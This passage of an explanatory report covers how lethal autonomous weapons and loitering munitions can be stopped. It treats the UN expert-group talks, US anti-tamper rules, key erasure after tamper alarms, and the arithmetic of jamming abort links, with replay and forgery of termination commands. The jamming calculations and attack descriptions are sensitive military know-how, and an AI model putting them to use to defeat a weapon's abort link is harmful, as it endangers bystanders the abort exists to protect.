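The same convention has been the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons, and its Group of Governmental Experts has discussed requiring a way to stop them. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft of that December, says that states should ensure that someone can deactivate a lethal autonomous weapon "in a timely manner" and/or that the weapon has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

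The "and/or" lets a state choose between a stop command and an automatic mechanism, although the two serve different purposes. A munition with no radio could comply by destroying itself when its battery ran low, even though nobody could abort its attack. The automatic mechanisms have nearly the same names as those in the mines protocol, but the draft sets no failure rates or deadlines for them and does not define "timely". It also uses the verb "should", which makes the provision only a recommendation.

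The draft covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. It would not cover the munition diving at the truck, because an operator selected the truck. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair distinguished at the September 2026 session between a particular formation the attackers have chosen and a general class of targets, in nearly the same way as the American directive.

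By July 2026 the measure had moved into a draft final report. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the paragraph on human control, which included the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon and assurances that only a human could change its target and mission parameters. The ICRC also wanted to keep the paragraph's detail. Its delegate told the session that some of the control measures required only that users be able to do certain things, not that they do them. For deactivation, this would mean building in a way to stop the weapon and letting the commander decide whether to stop it.

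Some states wanted a stronger duty. One proposal would have required humans to remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation, which comes close to a general right of override. Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person could probably not intervene meaningfully.

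Singapore is right that a person can do little in those seconds, but its example does not rule out a stop control. An operator who cannot judge each incoming missile may still be able to switch the gun off when a friendly aircraft takes off nearby. The objection applies better to a rule requiring a human decision on every shot than to one requiring a control that a human can use when there is time.

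The United Nations transcript shows that other governments resisted for broader reasons. Israel wanted human judgment to include system design, mission planning and the decision to activate, with no suggestion of continuous supervision. Canada did not regard the control measures as existing obligations, or think that they all had to apply together. Britain supported linking control to human judgment but said that human mechanisms were only part of the controls a state might need.

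The talks dealt much less with protecting the weapon. The December draft has no clause on hacking, jamming or capture, although the convention's members adopted guiding principles in 2019 under which developers should consider security against hacking and data spoofing. At the end of the September session, Türkiye put on record its reading that one of the control measures did not preclude autonomous functions within limits that a human had already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". If other states accept that reading, a machine could defend itself without an operator's approval each time. Türkiye did not say what should happen if that defence interfered with an order to stop.

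The main texts differ most on whether a weapon must be able to stop without a link:

| Text | Must a stop function exist? | Must it work without a link? | Does it rank protection against override? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | An operator must be able to terminate engagements only in operator-supervised weapons; others need procedures for deactivating functions | In part: a weapon that cannot keep within its limits must terminate the engagement or seek operator input | No |
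| Britain's JSP 936 | Not expressly | No; designers weigh failing safe against failing operational | No |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Recommended as one response to unintended behaviour | No | No |
| Additional Protocol I | Disputed | No | No |
| Hague Convention VIII (1907) | Yes, an automatic one for the mines and torpedoes it covers | Yes | No |
| Amended mines protocol (1996) | Yes, an automatic one for scattered anti-personnel mines | Yes | Yes, for anti-handling devices on self-deactivating mines |
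| UN draft (December 2025) | Recommended, by command or automatic | Only if the state chooses an automatic mechanism | No |

### How the talks ended

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The UN's disarmament office lists a revised draft from only the day before (UNODA, 2026). At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing (transcript in United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) also found that the report fell short of the progress states had made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

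Any part of the deactivation measure that remained in the report was not binding. The group recommended that the November review conference endorse its work "without prejudging its nature", that is, without deciding whether it would become law. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control was important but that each state should decide what forms and methods of control to use. On that view, Russia could decide for itself whether a weapon like the V2U needs a way for Russian officers to stop it.

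The review conference did not agree to negotiate binding rules. The convention has 128 states parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*) and works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. In the early hours of Saturday, November 21, supporters were still weakening their text to try to win over Russia and the United States. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions".

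The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and Løvold both attribute the failure to secure a treaty mandate to US and Russian opposition, although in Løvold's account Russia made the final objections.

That instrument could still include a deactivation rule, but Russia or the United States could veto any attempt to make the rule binding there. Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. A separate treaty would not need Russian or American consent, but it would bind either country only if that country joined.

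## How does anti-tamper protection work, and whom does it lock out?

Anti-tamper protection has to work when the weapon's owner is absent. If a munition lands in a field and somebody unscrews the casing, the electronics cannot reliably distinguish an enemy engineer from a friendly mechanic. The designers must decide in advance which signs count as tampering and how the weapon should respond. As a result, a mechanism meant to stop an enemy can also lock out a foreign customer, a repair crew or, in a bad design, the commander trying to abort an attack.

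### What the United States protects

The fear that an enemy will copy a weapon is older than electronics. *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition* (Huber and Scott, 1999) describes as an example Anthony Fokker's 1915 mechanism for firing a machine gun through a spinning propeller. The mechanism gave German pilots control of the air until one got lost in bad weather and the French captured him and his aircraft. The Allies then copied and improved it. After the United States introduced its AIM-9 air-to-air missile in the 1950s, the Soviet Union obtained the technology and built a clone.

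An uncrewed aircraft can expose secrets without any enemy action. Huber and Scott imagine one that comes down on enemy territory, probably because its engine failed, and leaves a new missile undamaged and in full view on the ground. The missile can defeat the enemy's jammers only because of its software, so anyone who extracts the software can update the jammers.

Exports are the other main worry. A captured weapon is often broken, but an export customer receives a working one and can examine it in a workshop for years. In its training material, the Defense Acquisition University (DAU) tells programmes to assume by default that their weapon will be as exposed as an exported one, the highest level of exposure.

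To identify critical program information, engineers break the weapon down into the smallest elements they can. They compare each element with what American and foreign industry can already do, and search a classified database for similar items that other programmes have listed. Unmodified commercial parts do not qualify. In the loitering munition described earlier, the camera and battery would probably be excluded, but the target-tracking software might qualify.

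The engineers then rate the risk to each item based on consequence, exposure and threat. Under the Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015), the consequence of a compromise includes the time and money the United States would need to regain its advantage. Exposure is how likely an adversary is to get hold of the weapon, and threat is the adversary's interest and skill.

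Officials disagree about which technologies and information are critical. *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, describes a programme manager who counted 400 critical technologies in one system, which an intelligence agency cut to about 50. Another manager called an entire system a single critical technology, while the agency identified about 15 within it. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) describes a programme that had identified critical information in its system while another service had identified none in a similar one. Strong protection on one weapon achieves little if an enemy can learn the same thing from a similar, unprotected one.

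The definitions were still a problem in 2022, when a Pentagon briefing, *Critical Program Information Identification* (Woods, 2022), listed several that were in force at once. It also relayed industry's complaint that "unnecessary anti-tamper hurts the warfighter" by diverting money to old technology. Woods proposed a narrower term for technology that is on the weapon itself and can be reverse-engineered.

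### Who approves the plan

Each programme with something to protect writes an anti-tamper plan. According to the Department of Defense's anti-tamper directive, the plan covers the critical items, the chosen protections, how to evaluate them and, where applicable, how to manage the keys.

The Department of the Air Force's *Technology and Program Protection to Maintain Technological Advantage* (2022) requires its programmes to submit the plan for review before Milestones A, B and C, which roughly mark the start of technology development, full engineering and production. Foreign sales also need plans. *PPP Evaluation Criteria*, an archived checklist for reviewing protection plans, calls for a concept at Milestone A, an initial plan before the preliminary design review and a final plan before the critical design review.

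The official who decides whether a programme may pass a milestone also approves its anti-tamper plan. The secretary of the Air Force, who runs anti-tamper protection for the whole Pentagon, advises that official in writing on whether the plan is adequate. Before an export, the Air Force must also confirm that the weapon meets its anti-tamper requirements.

The early deadlines exist because late protection is expensive. In the 2004 audit, one programme estimated that anti-tamper had added $31 million, or 10 percent, to the total unit cost of an upgrade. Another expected to spend $87 million protecting two technologies, about half of it on testing, and thought the work might take five years. It planned to apply the protection only if officials approved the system for export. GAO's 2003 fieldwork covered just 17 programmes, so these figures are examples rather than averages.

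Four of the five programmes that GAO asked in its follow-up also had difficulty deciding how much protection was enough. GAO recommended departmentwide direction and later closed that recommendation as implemented, although the manual it was relying on was still a draft.

### How the protection works

The official sequence for anti-tamper protection is deter, impede, detect and respond. Deterrence depends partly on publicity. Huber and Scott describe a US policy of acknowledging that weapons contain anti-tamper techniques while disclosing no details. An enemy engineer with only one captured specimen therefore knows that a mistake could ruin it but doesn't know which mistakes to avoid.

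Anti-tamper protection mostly impedes or delays attackers, since no technique is foolproof. Encryption scrambles the weapon's stored software so that nobody can read it without a key. Huber and Scott reproduce 1997 estimates that trying every possible key would take 35 hours for a 56-bit key, a year for 64 bits and 70,000 years for 80 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so eight extra bits make the search 256 times longer. Computers have become much faster since then, but a designer can easily compensate by choosing a longer key.

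The weak point in encrypting a munition's software is where the key is stored. The munition has to decrypt the software to run it, so the key must be on board or the crew must load it before launch. An enemy who has the munition will look for the key instead of guessing it. Designers therefore add physical obstacles, such as a thin opaque coating that makes a chip hard to extract or dissect without badly damaging it.

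Signing a weapon's software protects it against alteration. The developer uses a secret key to compute a signature for each approved version, and the weapon checks the signature with a matching public key before running the software. The check fails if anyone has changed the software. The public key can't produce new signatures, so an enemy who extracts it from a captured weapon gains very little.

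The delay only has to last as long as the secret is worth keeping. Huber and Scott point out that commercial chips may overtake a special military processor within three to five years, which would make heavy protection a waste. They also question whether a programme with a $50 million development budget should spend $10 million on five years of protection.

Sensors detect signs of tampering, such as an opened cover or an abnormal voltage or temperature. A common response is to erase the encryption keys, which takes very little energy and leaves the encrypted software intact but unreadable. The Air Force requires certain external interfaces to meet FIPS 140-3, a public US standard for cryptographic equipment. The standard's higher levels require circuits that erase unprotected keys when someone opens the cover. A harsher response is to disable components permanently, and Huber and Scott list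 self-destructing parts among the known techniques.

Air Force programmes must report tamper events in fielded systems, and the Pentagon's policy chief may change the department's international policy as a result. An attempt to open a missile could therefore affect which countries are allowed to buy missiles later.

### Erasing the key that the abort needs

Suppose shrapnel hits a loitering munition in flight and a sensor registers a breach. The tamper response erases every key on board. The software already running may keep the munition flying, but when the operator sends an abort, the receiver no longer has the key it needs to verify the command.

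The designer has three bad options here. The munition can reject every command, so the attack goes ahead. It can accept any abort, so an enemy who triggers the sensor can then stop the munition with a forged abort. Or it can switch to its default behaviour, which is probably the best of the three but depends on instructions written before launch.

Separate keys avoid most of this problem. If one key protects the software and another authenticates commands, the tamper response can erase the software key immediately and keep the command key until the munition is on the ground. The enemy could recover the command key, but giving each munition its own limits the damage to a weapon that its owner has already lost. Signed commands are better, because the munition holds only a public key, which cannot be used to forge an abort and does not need erasing. The designer still has to prevent the enemy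 from replacing that public key.

US rules allow this solution but don't require it. The Pentagon instruction that the Department of the Air Force reprints requires a design to address how the system separates or partitions its functions, and how it "maintains priority system functions under adverse conditions". The instruction does not list the abort as a priority function.

The abort receiver could fall outside both of the Pentagon's categories. Critical program information has to contribute to a technical advantage, and a simple receiver may not. According to Woods, a mission-critical function is one whose compromise would make the system less effective at its core mission, but a munition with a broken abort receiver can still hit its target just as well. Directive 3000.09 gives designers a reason to protect the receiver anyway, since it requires procedures for deactivating functions,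 but someone on the programme has to connect that requirement to protecting the receiver.

Outsiders have difficulty checking whether a given munition has separate keys. According to the 2004 audit, programmes record their anti-tamper decisions in a classified annex.

### Signed software and urgent fixes

If a munition's software starts to mistake a type of ambulance for a military truck, an engineer with the unit might write a correction in an afternoon, but can't install it on the munitions until whoever holds the signing key approves it. The protection blocks unapproved changes by design, because an enemy who got into a maintenance laptop would otherwise have the same access as the engineer.

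Directive 3000.09 requires tests to show that the Pentagon can rapidly reprogram an autonomous weapon. The protection rules add work to each change, since engineers must reassess a system's security vulnerabilities after any engineering modification. But the pressure for speed is growing. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction issued under the Pentagon's newer name, the Department of War, took effect on September 8 and aims "to maximize lethality in an era of software-defined warfare".

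The documented approach is to get software changes signed faster instead of bypassing the signature requirement. The Pentagon instruction directs software programmes to consider security measures that support automated integration and delivery, so that computers run many of the checks each time a developer changes the code. The Air Force supplement directs programmes to existing "software factory" services. This is evidence that such services exist, but not that they can deliver a signed correction to a munition at the front within a day.

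A designer can also let units change some settings, such as the areas where the munition may not attack, without changing the signed code. Those changes need authentication too, or an enemy could use them to put a target off limits. Until the fix arrives, the commander can stop launching the munition, which requires no signature.

### Secrecy and audit

The ethical principles in Directive 3000.09 call for relevant personnel to be able to understand and audit an AI system's methods, data and design documents. Anti-tamper protection hides much of the same material, but only relevant personnel need access to it, which makes the two demands easier to reconcile. An inspector with the right clearance can examine the software at a test site without exposing anything to an enemy.

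The anti-tamper directive also requires people independent of the programme to evaluate the protection. In 2008 GAO described a team with members from across the department that verified and validated the techniques, but it also found a programme that had not coordinated with such a team. The programme's officials thought that meeting the National Security Agency's hundreds of information assurance requirements should be enough. Pentagon officials told GAO that those requirements overlapped with anti-tamper but did not guarantee it.

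Auditing is harder after an accident. If the munition hits the bus from the earlier example, its log might show whether an abort arrived and why the munition did not act on it. But if a tamper response erased the keys during the crash, investigators might be unable to read the log. Ordinary cryptography can solve this if the munition encrypts its log with a public key and headquarters keeps the matching secret key. Nobody can then read the log from the wreckage alone, but headquarters can still read it after the munition erases its own keys. This helps only if the memory survives, and it leaves the army that launched the munition in control of the evidence.

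### False alarms

A tamper sensor has to detect a patient intruder without being triggered by years of heat, cold and rough handling. Making it more sensitive also makes false alarms more likely. If an army stores 5,000 munitions for ten years, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a false alarm, about 50 will disable themselves without any tampering. An army could tolerate that loss if the failures were scattered, but it would be much worse if one heatwave or faulty update triggered thousands of sensors in the same week.

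The audits describe cases in which anti-tamper protection caused problems in the weapon without any alarm. In 2004 GAO described a programme whose anti-tamper coating made the system malfunction. The programme asked a national laboratory for help, but the laboratory's solution melted key components. The contractor eventually developed a coating that worked. In a second programme, the team applying the coating had not coordinated with the teams working on the rest of the system. The programme therefore discovered problems with the coating only shortly before production, and got a temporary waiver to test the system without it.

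Repair crews face a more direct danger. Huber and Scott warn that maintenance may be hard if opening a lid sets off an explosive.

Graded responses would reduce the harm from false alarms. The weapon might only record an ambiguous signal, but erase its software key after a clearer one and destroy components only when several independent signs pointed to tampering. A depot with the right equipment could reload an erased key. The Department of Defense's definition of a response is broad enough to include all of these, but neither it nor the anti-tamper directive sets out a scale. A manufacturer that used one would have good reason to keep it secret, since an enemy could exploit knowledge of the thresholds.

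Where suitable anti-tamper protection does not exist, people can guard the equipment instead. One programme in the 2004 audit needed a technique for miniaturised parts that was running about four years late. The Pentagon let it rely on American personnel, who would keep the unit in a locked room when it was used abroad. Pentagon officials considered this less reliable than anti-tamper protection. Relying on people avoids false alarms, but it makes the foreign host's access depend on the American personnel.

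### Safe for secrets, dangerous for bystanders

The state that best protects a weapon's secrets may not be the safest for people nearby. The table compares some possible responses for the loitering munition, which are illustrative and not settings from a real weapon.

| Response to a tamper alarm | Are the secrets safe? | Are bystanders safe? | Can the operator still abort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the event and carry on | No, if the tampering is real | As safe as before | Yes |
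| Erase only the software key | Mostly, once the munition loses power | As safe as before in flight, if the software keeps running; on the ground, the warhead may still be live | Yes, if commands use a different key |
| Erase every key | Mostly, once the munition loses power | In flight, this depends on the default behaviour; on the ground, the warhead may still be live | No, if checking a command needs one of those keys |
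| Cut the motor and guidance | No | Not over a town, because the munition falls wherever it happens to be | No, it is already falling |
| Disarm the warhead and leave the electronics alone | No | Much safer, although the munition can still fall on someone and its explosive remains | Yes |
| Destroy the electronics with a small charge | Yes, if the charge works | No, for anyone handling it | Only through a separate circuit |
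| Detonate the warhead | Mostly | No, unless the area is empty | No |

For a munition on the ground, erasing the keys and disarming the warhead is probably the best combination. Neither step endangers the person holding it, whether an enemy soldier, a child or a bomb-disposal technician. Detonation may destroy more of the hardware, but the munition cannot reliably identify who is standing beside it. The amended mines protocol addresses a similar danger by banning anti-handling devices that stay active after a self-deactivating mine has deactivated. The Pentagon's anti-tamper directive concerns the loss of critical program information and contains no rule about bystanders, so any such rule has to come from a programme's safety requirements.

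While a munition is in flight, the enemy does not have it, so erasing its secrets can usually wait a few minutes, but the people below may need the abort immediately. A designer could therefore make the tamper response depend on whether the munition is flying, and postpone any step that would interfere with steering or the command receiver. The drawback is that the keys may still be on board for a short time after a crash.

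The designer can also put the means of stopping the weapon outside the protected boundary, in a simple circuit with its own receiver and battery that can cut the motor or keep the warhead from arming. The circuit contains no technology worth stealing, so the tamper response doesn't need to disable it, and it still works after the main computer has erased its keys. Many space rockets already carry a destruct system with receivers and batteries separate from the guidance computer.

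A second receiver and battery add weight and cost to a munition that a soldier carries in a tube. A saboteur could also reach the circuit more easily than anything inside the boundary, so crews would need to test it before launch. The circuit must still authenticate the stop command.

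## How does an abort command get through jamming and forgery?

A tamper-resistant stop circuit is useless if the stop command never reaches it. The command has to arrive strongly enough for the receiver to pick it out from enemy jamming, and it has to carry proof that it comes from the munition's own side. Receiving and verifying the command both take time, and a munition in a dive has only seconds before impact.

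### Who sets the requirement

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires "cyber survivability" and, for the details, refers to two Pentagon instructions and the manual of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). JCIDS was the Joint Staff's process for approving requirements for new weapons. The directive does not specify how much jamming an abort link must withstand.

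Under JCIDS, survivability was a key performance parameter, one of a weapon's few essential performance targets. According to CSIAC (2023), a Pentagon information centre, the Joint Staff added a cyber survivability endorsement to that target in 2017, after annual test reports prompted the deputy secretary of defense to order action. The Joint Staff has since reviewed over 340 requirements documents covering more than 200 systems, according to its *Cyber Survivability Endorsement Implementation Guide*.

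The endorsement was deliberately less strict than a separate cyber target. NDIA's *CSE support to future and legacy DoD systems* (2021), a briefing for the defence industry's trade association, explains that this let programme managers keep trading cyber survivability against cost, schedule and performance. The briefing also warns against judging security by the number of controls a system meets. A system that meets 90 percent of them may be easier to disable than one that meets 70 percent, depending on which weaknesses the controls cover. So a munition could pass most of its security checks and still have a vulnerable abort receiver.

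The Pentagon then abolished the process. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025) covered the first order, dated August 20, and quoted a service official who welcomed the speed but asked, "Are we moving faster in the right direction?" A version dated November 7, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), gave the Joint Staff 120 days, until early March 2026, to rescind the JCIDS manuals. Each military service now decides its own requirements, and the Joint Staff validates them only when the law requires it.

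The November memo names no replacement for the manual's survivability rules. The Joint Staff may keep a JCIDS function if a statute requires it or if it helps deliver weapons on time, so the cyber reviews could continue. But the memo also requires the services to eliminate reviews and certifications that add little value, and a service in a hurry might well decide that the cyber endorsement is one of these. The memo requires officials to remove references to JCIDS from the Pentagon's 5000-series directives and other relevant policies. Directive 3000.09 belongs to a different series, and its public text still cites the manual.

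The directive still requires tests, but in practice the service that buys a munition now decides how much jamming and hacking the abort link must survive to pass them.

### The arithmetic of jamming

Engineers start from the ratio of the jammer's signal to the operator's signal at the munition's receiver:

J/S = (jammer power / operator power) × (operator distance / jammer distance)²

Both distances are measured to the munition. They are squared because a radio signal spreads out as it travels, so a transmitter twice as far away delivers a quarter of the power. The formula assumes that nothing blocks either signal and that the munition's antenna receives equally well from both directions.

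If the two transmitters are equally powerful, and the operator is 20 km from the munition and the jammer 2 km away, the munition receives 10 squared, or 100, times as much power from the jammer as from the operator. Engineers call this ratio 20 decibels (dB). Every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so they can add and subtract decibels instead of multiplying and dividing ratios.

Spread-spectrum radio lets a receiver recover a signal from noise 100 times (20 dB) stronger, which an ordinary receiver can't do. The transmitter spreads each bit over a much wider band of frequencies than it needs, using a pattern shared with the receiver. The receiver reverses the pattern, which gathers the operator's signal back together but leaves the jammer's noise spread out. If this gives a gain of 30 dB, the operator's signal goes from 20 dB weaker than the noise to 10 dB stronger, which is just enough for a receiver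 that needs a 10 dB margin.

At 1 km from the jammer the ratio rises to 400, or 26 dB. The lead shrinks to 4 dB and the link fails.

The ratio therefore keeps rising during a dive if the jammer is on the target.

### Sending the abort slowly

The gain from spreading is roughly the bandwidth divided by the data rate. A link that uses 10 megahertz to carry 10,000 bits a second has a gain of 1,000, which is the 30 dB in the example. Cutting the rate to 100 bits a second at the same bandwidth raises the gain to 50 dB, because the transmitter can put a hundred times as much energy into each bit. That rate is too slow for video but fast enough for an abort command, which is a very short message.

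The table keeps the operator at 20 km, the two transmitters equally powerful and the command 64 bits long.

| Data rate (bits a second) | Gain from spreading | How close the jammer can be before the link fails | Time to send the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 dB | 2 km | 0.006 seconds |
| 1,000 | 40 dB | 630 m | 0.06 seconds |
| 100 | 50 dB | 200 m | 0.64 seconds |
| 10 | 60 dB | 63 m | 6.4 seconds |

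In the earlier example, a munition was diving at a truck at 60 metres per second when a bus pulled up. The operator pressed the abort two seconds later, when the munition was 180 metres from the truck. If the truck carried this jammer, none of the four settings would get the abort through in time to save the bus. The link at 100 bits a second would have failed a third of a second before the operator pressed the abort. The link at 10 bits a second would still work, but the munition would hit the truck before the message had finished.

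Making the operator's transmitter four times as powerful would halve every distance in the third column. The slow link would then hold until the munition was 100 metres from the truck. The full command would arrive at about 142 metres, 2.4 seconds before impact, and the munition needs 1.5 seconds to pull clear. An antenna that receives well from behind and poorly from the front would also help, as would a relay aircraft closer to the munition. An enemy could offset these gains with a more powerful jammer.

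Video travels in the opposite direction, from the munition to the operator, so it fails under different conditions. Jamming the video means interfering with the operator's receiver, which is 20 km from a jammer on the truck. An operator could therefore see the bus clearly but be unable to call off the attack. During the search, a much stronger jammer can do the reverse, blocking the video while a slow recall still gets through. The recall is still useful without video, because a commander may learn from someone else that friendly troops have moved into the area or that a ceasefire has begun.

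### From tones to encrypted commands

Rocket ranges have the longest public record of stopping a vehicle by radio. On the Space Shuttle, a range safety officer could destroy a booster that left its flight path. NASA's *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems* describes explosive charges that cut open the motor casing along 70 percent of its length. Each booster had two antennas and two receivers for the destruct command.

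For decades, the abort command was a set of audio tones sent in a fixed order over FM radio. The Range Commanders Council's *Enhanced Flight Termination System Study* (2002), written for the main US test ranges, describes how this older system resisted interference. An FM receiver stays locked onto the strongest signal it receives, so the ranges used very powerful transmitters, up to 10 kilowatts at Cape Canaveral's stations. A soldier launching a munition from a tube has no transmitter that powerful.

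The tones gave limited protection against forgery. For sensitive launches, the National Security Agency (NSA) assigned secret tone sequences from a larger set, known as the high-alphabet system. Staff used approved devices to load these into the rocket's receiver and the ground equipment. Before launch, they tested the link with a harmless command and never transmitted the real arm and destruct codes.

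The NSA reviewed both versions for the study. It judged the high-alphabet system adequate for the near future if everyone followed the operating rules exactly. It judged the standard tones adequate only for payloads that did not matter to national security. The rules for both seemed too cumbersome for practical use. The agency recommended a single new system that relied more on cryptography and less on procedure.

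The study proposed an encrypted digital message to replace the tones. Its listed fields add up to 64 bits:

| Field | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 16 | Identifies the test range |
| Transmitter | 4 | Identifies the ground station |
| Vehicle | 20 | Picks out one of about a million vehicles |
| Command | 6 | Allows up to 64 different commands |
| Counter | 12 | Helps to expose old messages |
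| Check channel | 1 | Shows that the link is working |
| User-defined | 5 | Left to the range |

The command takes up less than a tenth of the 64 bits, and much of the rest identifies the sender and receiver. Bits for timing and error checking are added to these 64.

A forger without the key can only send random bits and hope they decrypt into a valid message. If the receiver checks the range, the vehicle and the command, 42 bits must be correct, and the chance of that is about one in 4.4 trillion.

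Replay is the easier attack because an enemy can record a genuine abort and resend it without understanding it. The vehicle field stops a recording from working on a different munition. The counter stops it from working twice on the same one, because the receiver refuses any message whose number is not higher than the last it accepted. But if jamming kept the original abort from arriving, its number is still unused, so an enemy who recorded it could deliver it ten minutes later, after the commander had decided to go ahead. An expiry time in the message prevents this, provided that the munition has a reliable clock.

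The ranges adopted encrypted commands but still use tones. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) covers both tone receivers and the newer "enhanced" type, and drops the sections on high-alphabet receivers. Either type must receive a valid arm command before acting on a terminate command. The signal must be at least 12 dB, or about 16 times, stronger than the minimum the receiver needs, in nearly every direction around the vehicle. An enhanced receiver may misread no more than one message in 10,000.

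Encryption did little to protect these links from jamming. The 2002 study rejected spread spectrum, partly because fast-moving rockets shift the signal's frequency and partly because the ranges wanted to keep their existing amplifiers. The 2025 standard requires a receiver to reject an interfering signal only if it has less than 80 percent of the power of the real one. That is a jamming ratio of about minus 1 dB, whereas the munition's link could tolerate plus 20 dB. The requirement is reasonable on a test range, where the main worry is stray interference. In a weapon, the same design would leave the abort command fairly easy to block, though very hard to forge.

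Secure commands also used to take longer. In the study's survey, Cape Canaveral listed a delay between the button press and the receiver's response of 262 milliseconds in non-secure mode, 1,060 milliseconds for secure launches without a crew and 2,033 milliseconds for crewed ones. With a 2,033-millisecond delay, the operator in the bus example would be half a second too late even without jamming. The 2025 standard gives an enhanced receiver one millisecond to act on a complete message, so the cryptography need not be the slow part. At Cape Canaveral, the commands also had to pass through a control centre and landlines to distant transmitters.

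### Keys

Range staff load keys into one rocket at a time, in a guarded building, for a launch date they know in advance. An army has to get keys into thousands of munitions and into every ground station that might control them, including the station that takes over when the first crew moves or dies. If a crew doesn't have the right key, the munition will reject its abort command just as it would reject a forged one.

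Losing a shared key is hard to recover from because the army has to replace it everywhere at once. The army can easily load a new key into munitions in a depot, but it can't safely send one to munitions already in the air over a link that the enemy may now control. The commander then has to choose between ignoring all stop commands and accepting some that may be forged. The commander also has to know that the key was lost, and may not find out if someone extracts it from a munition that crashed behind enemy lines.

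Giving each munition its own key limits the damage from a capture, as in the earlier example, but it makes a mass recall slow. If a ceasefire begins while 500 munitions are in the air, one station sending 500 separate commands at 100 bits a second needs more than five minutes. A single broadcast under a shared key would take 0.64 seconds.

Signed commands avoid this choice, since all the munitions can safely share a public key, but signatures are long. A common type adds 512 bits, so a signed 64-bit command takes nearly six seconds to send at 100 bits a second, and signatures built to withstand quantum computers are longer still. That delay is acceptable for a recall but too long once a munition is diving. A sensible design might therefore use a short command under the munition's individual key for a late abort and a signed broadcast to recall all the munitions.

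### Rules in place of a radio

Range safety engineers can also do without the command. An autonomous flight safety system is an onboard computer that ends the flight if the vehicle breaks rules that safety staff approved before launch. Chuck Loftin, who managed NASA's range safety programme, said in NASA's *Range Safety Group Sets Sights on Autonomous Flight Systems Policy* (2016) that the community was "getting away from 'man-in-the-loop' type systems".

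The rocket carries the rules in a file called the mission data load. A simple file might contain a line on the map that the rocket must not cross. During the flight, the computer works out the rocket's position from satellite navigation and motion sensors, compares it with the rules, and fires the termination charge if the rocket breaks one. An enemy can't jam or forge the destruct command because nobody transmits one. Somebody could still feed the computer false satellite positions, which is one reason to check them against the motion sensors.

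Most of the human work happens before launch. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Flight Termination System* page lists a timeline and test cases for validating the data load. It also lists requirements for a launch-day console display, so people still watch the flight.

The system has to fail in a safe direction too. If the computer can survive only a one-millisecond loss of power, the Range Commanders Council wants a separate circuit to end the flight after half a millisecond, while the equipment still works. (Some radio-commanded vehicles also terminate when they lose the link, a default that would cost an army a lot of munitions.)

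Replacing the safety officer with a computer moves human control to an earlier point and gives up some of it. An officer with a destruct button could notice something that the criteria written before launch had missed, which the computer can't do. If nobody has kept a radio command as a back-up, nobody can correct the computer either. One can still argue that little has changed, because the officer was also applying criteria written before launch, and the computer applies them faster and without a radio link.

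For rockets this seems a good trade. The main question is whether the vehicle is heading somewhere it could hurt people, which is largely a matter of geometry, and the range can clear the area beforehand. Some limits on a munition are just as simple. It can check for itself that it is inside its search area and that its 20 minutes are not up, however heavy the jamming is. Protecting the bus is harder, because a rule such as "turn away if a civilian vehicle is within 30 metres of the target" depends on whether the camera can tell a bus from an army lorry in a few seconds. Officials who approve that rule are also approving the recognition software, which is much harder to validate than a boundary on a map.

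Rocket ranges also separate the people who want the mission to succeed from those who can stop it. Under the 2025 standard, range safety staff control the termination system, and the organisation flying the vehicle may not activate it without their approval. If the termination system is autonomous, that independence depends on who approves its rules. Armies rarely have this separation, since the commander who wants the truck destroyed usually also decides whether to abort.

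### Abort functions in fielded munitions

Many military missiles and drones have flown with a remote stop installed to protect the test range. The 2002 study lists tactical missiles, target drones and uncrewed aircraft among the users of termination receivers. The command can destroy the vehicle or, on a remotely piloted aircraft, start a pre-programmed landing. The equipment is there for the range's safety, so a successful termination in a test is not evidence that the wartime version can be stopped. For example, the United States fits destruct systems to its long-range nuclear missiles for test flights, but not to the ones on alert.

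Weapons that can be aborted in combat use different kinds of links to their operators. The Switchblade's advertised wave-off uses a radio link to a nearby crew, so the arithmetic above applies fairly directly. Controllers can send the US Navy's Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile to a different target in flight over a satellite link. If the satellite is in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, the formula gives a jamming ratio of 85 dB for a jammer of equal power 2 km from the missile. Spreading alone is unlikely to overcome that, so the missile also needs an antenna that faces the sky and picks up little from the ground.

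Some versions of Israel's Spike missile unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them. The cable carries video from the missile's camera to the operator, who can send commands back to change the target or abort the attack. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, and forging a command would require physical access to the cable or the launcher. But the cable limits the missile's range, and if it snaps, the operator can no longer see the video or abort the attack.

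## Why can nuclear missiles be locked but not recalled?

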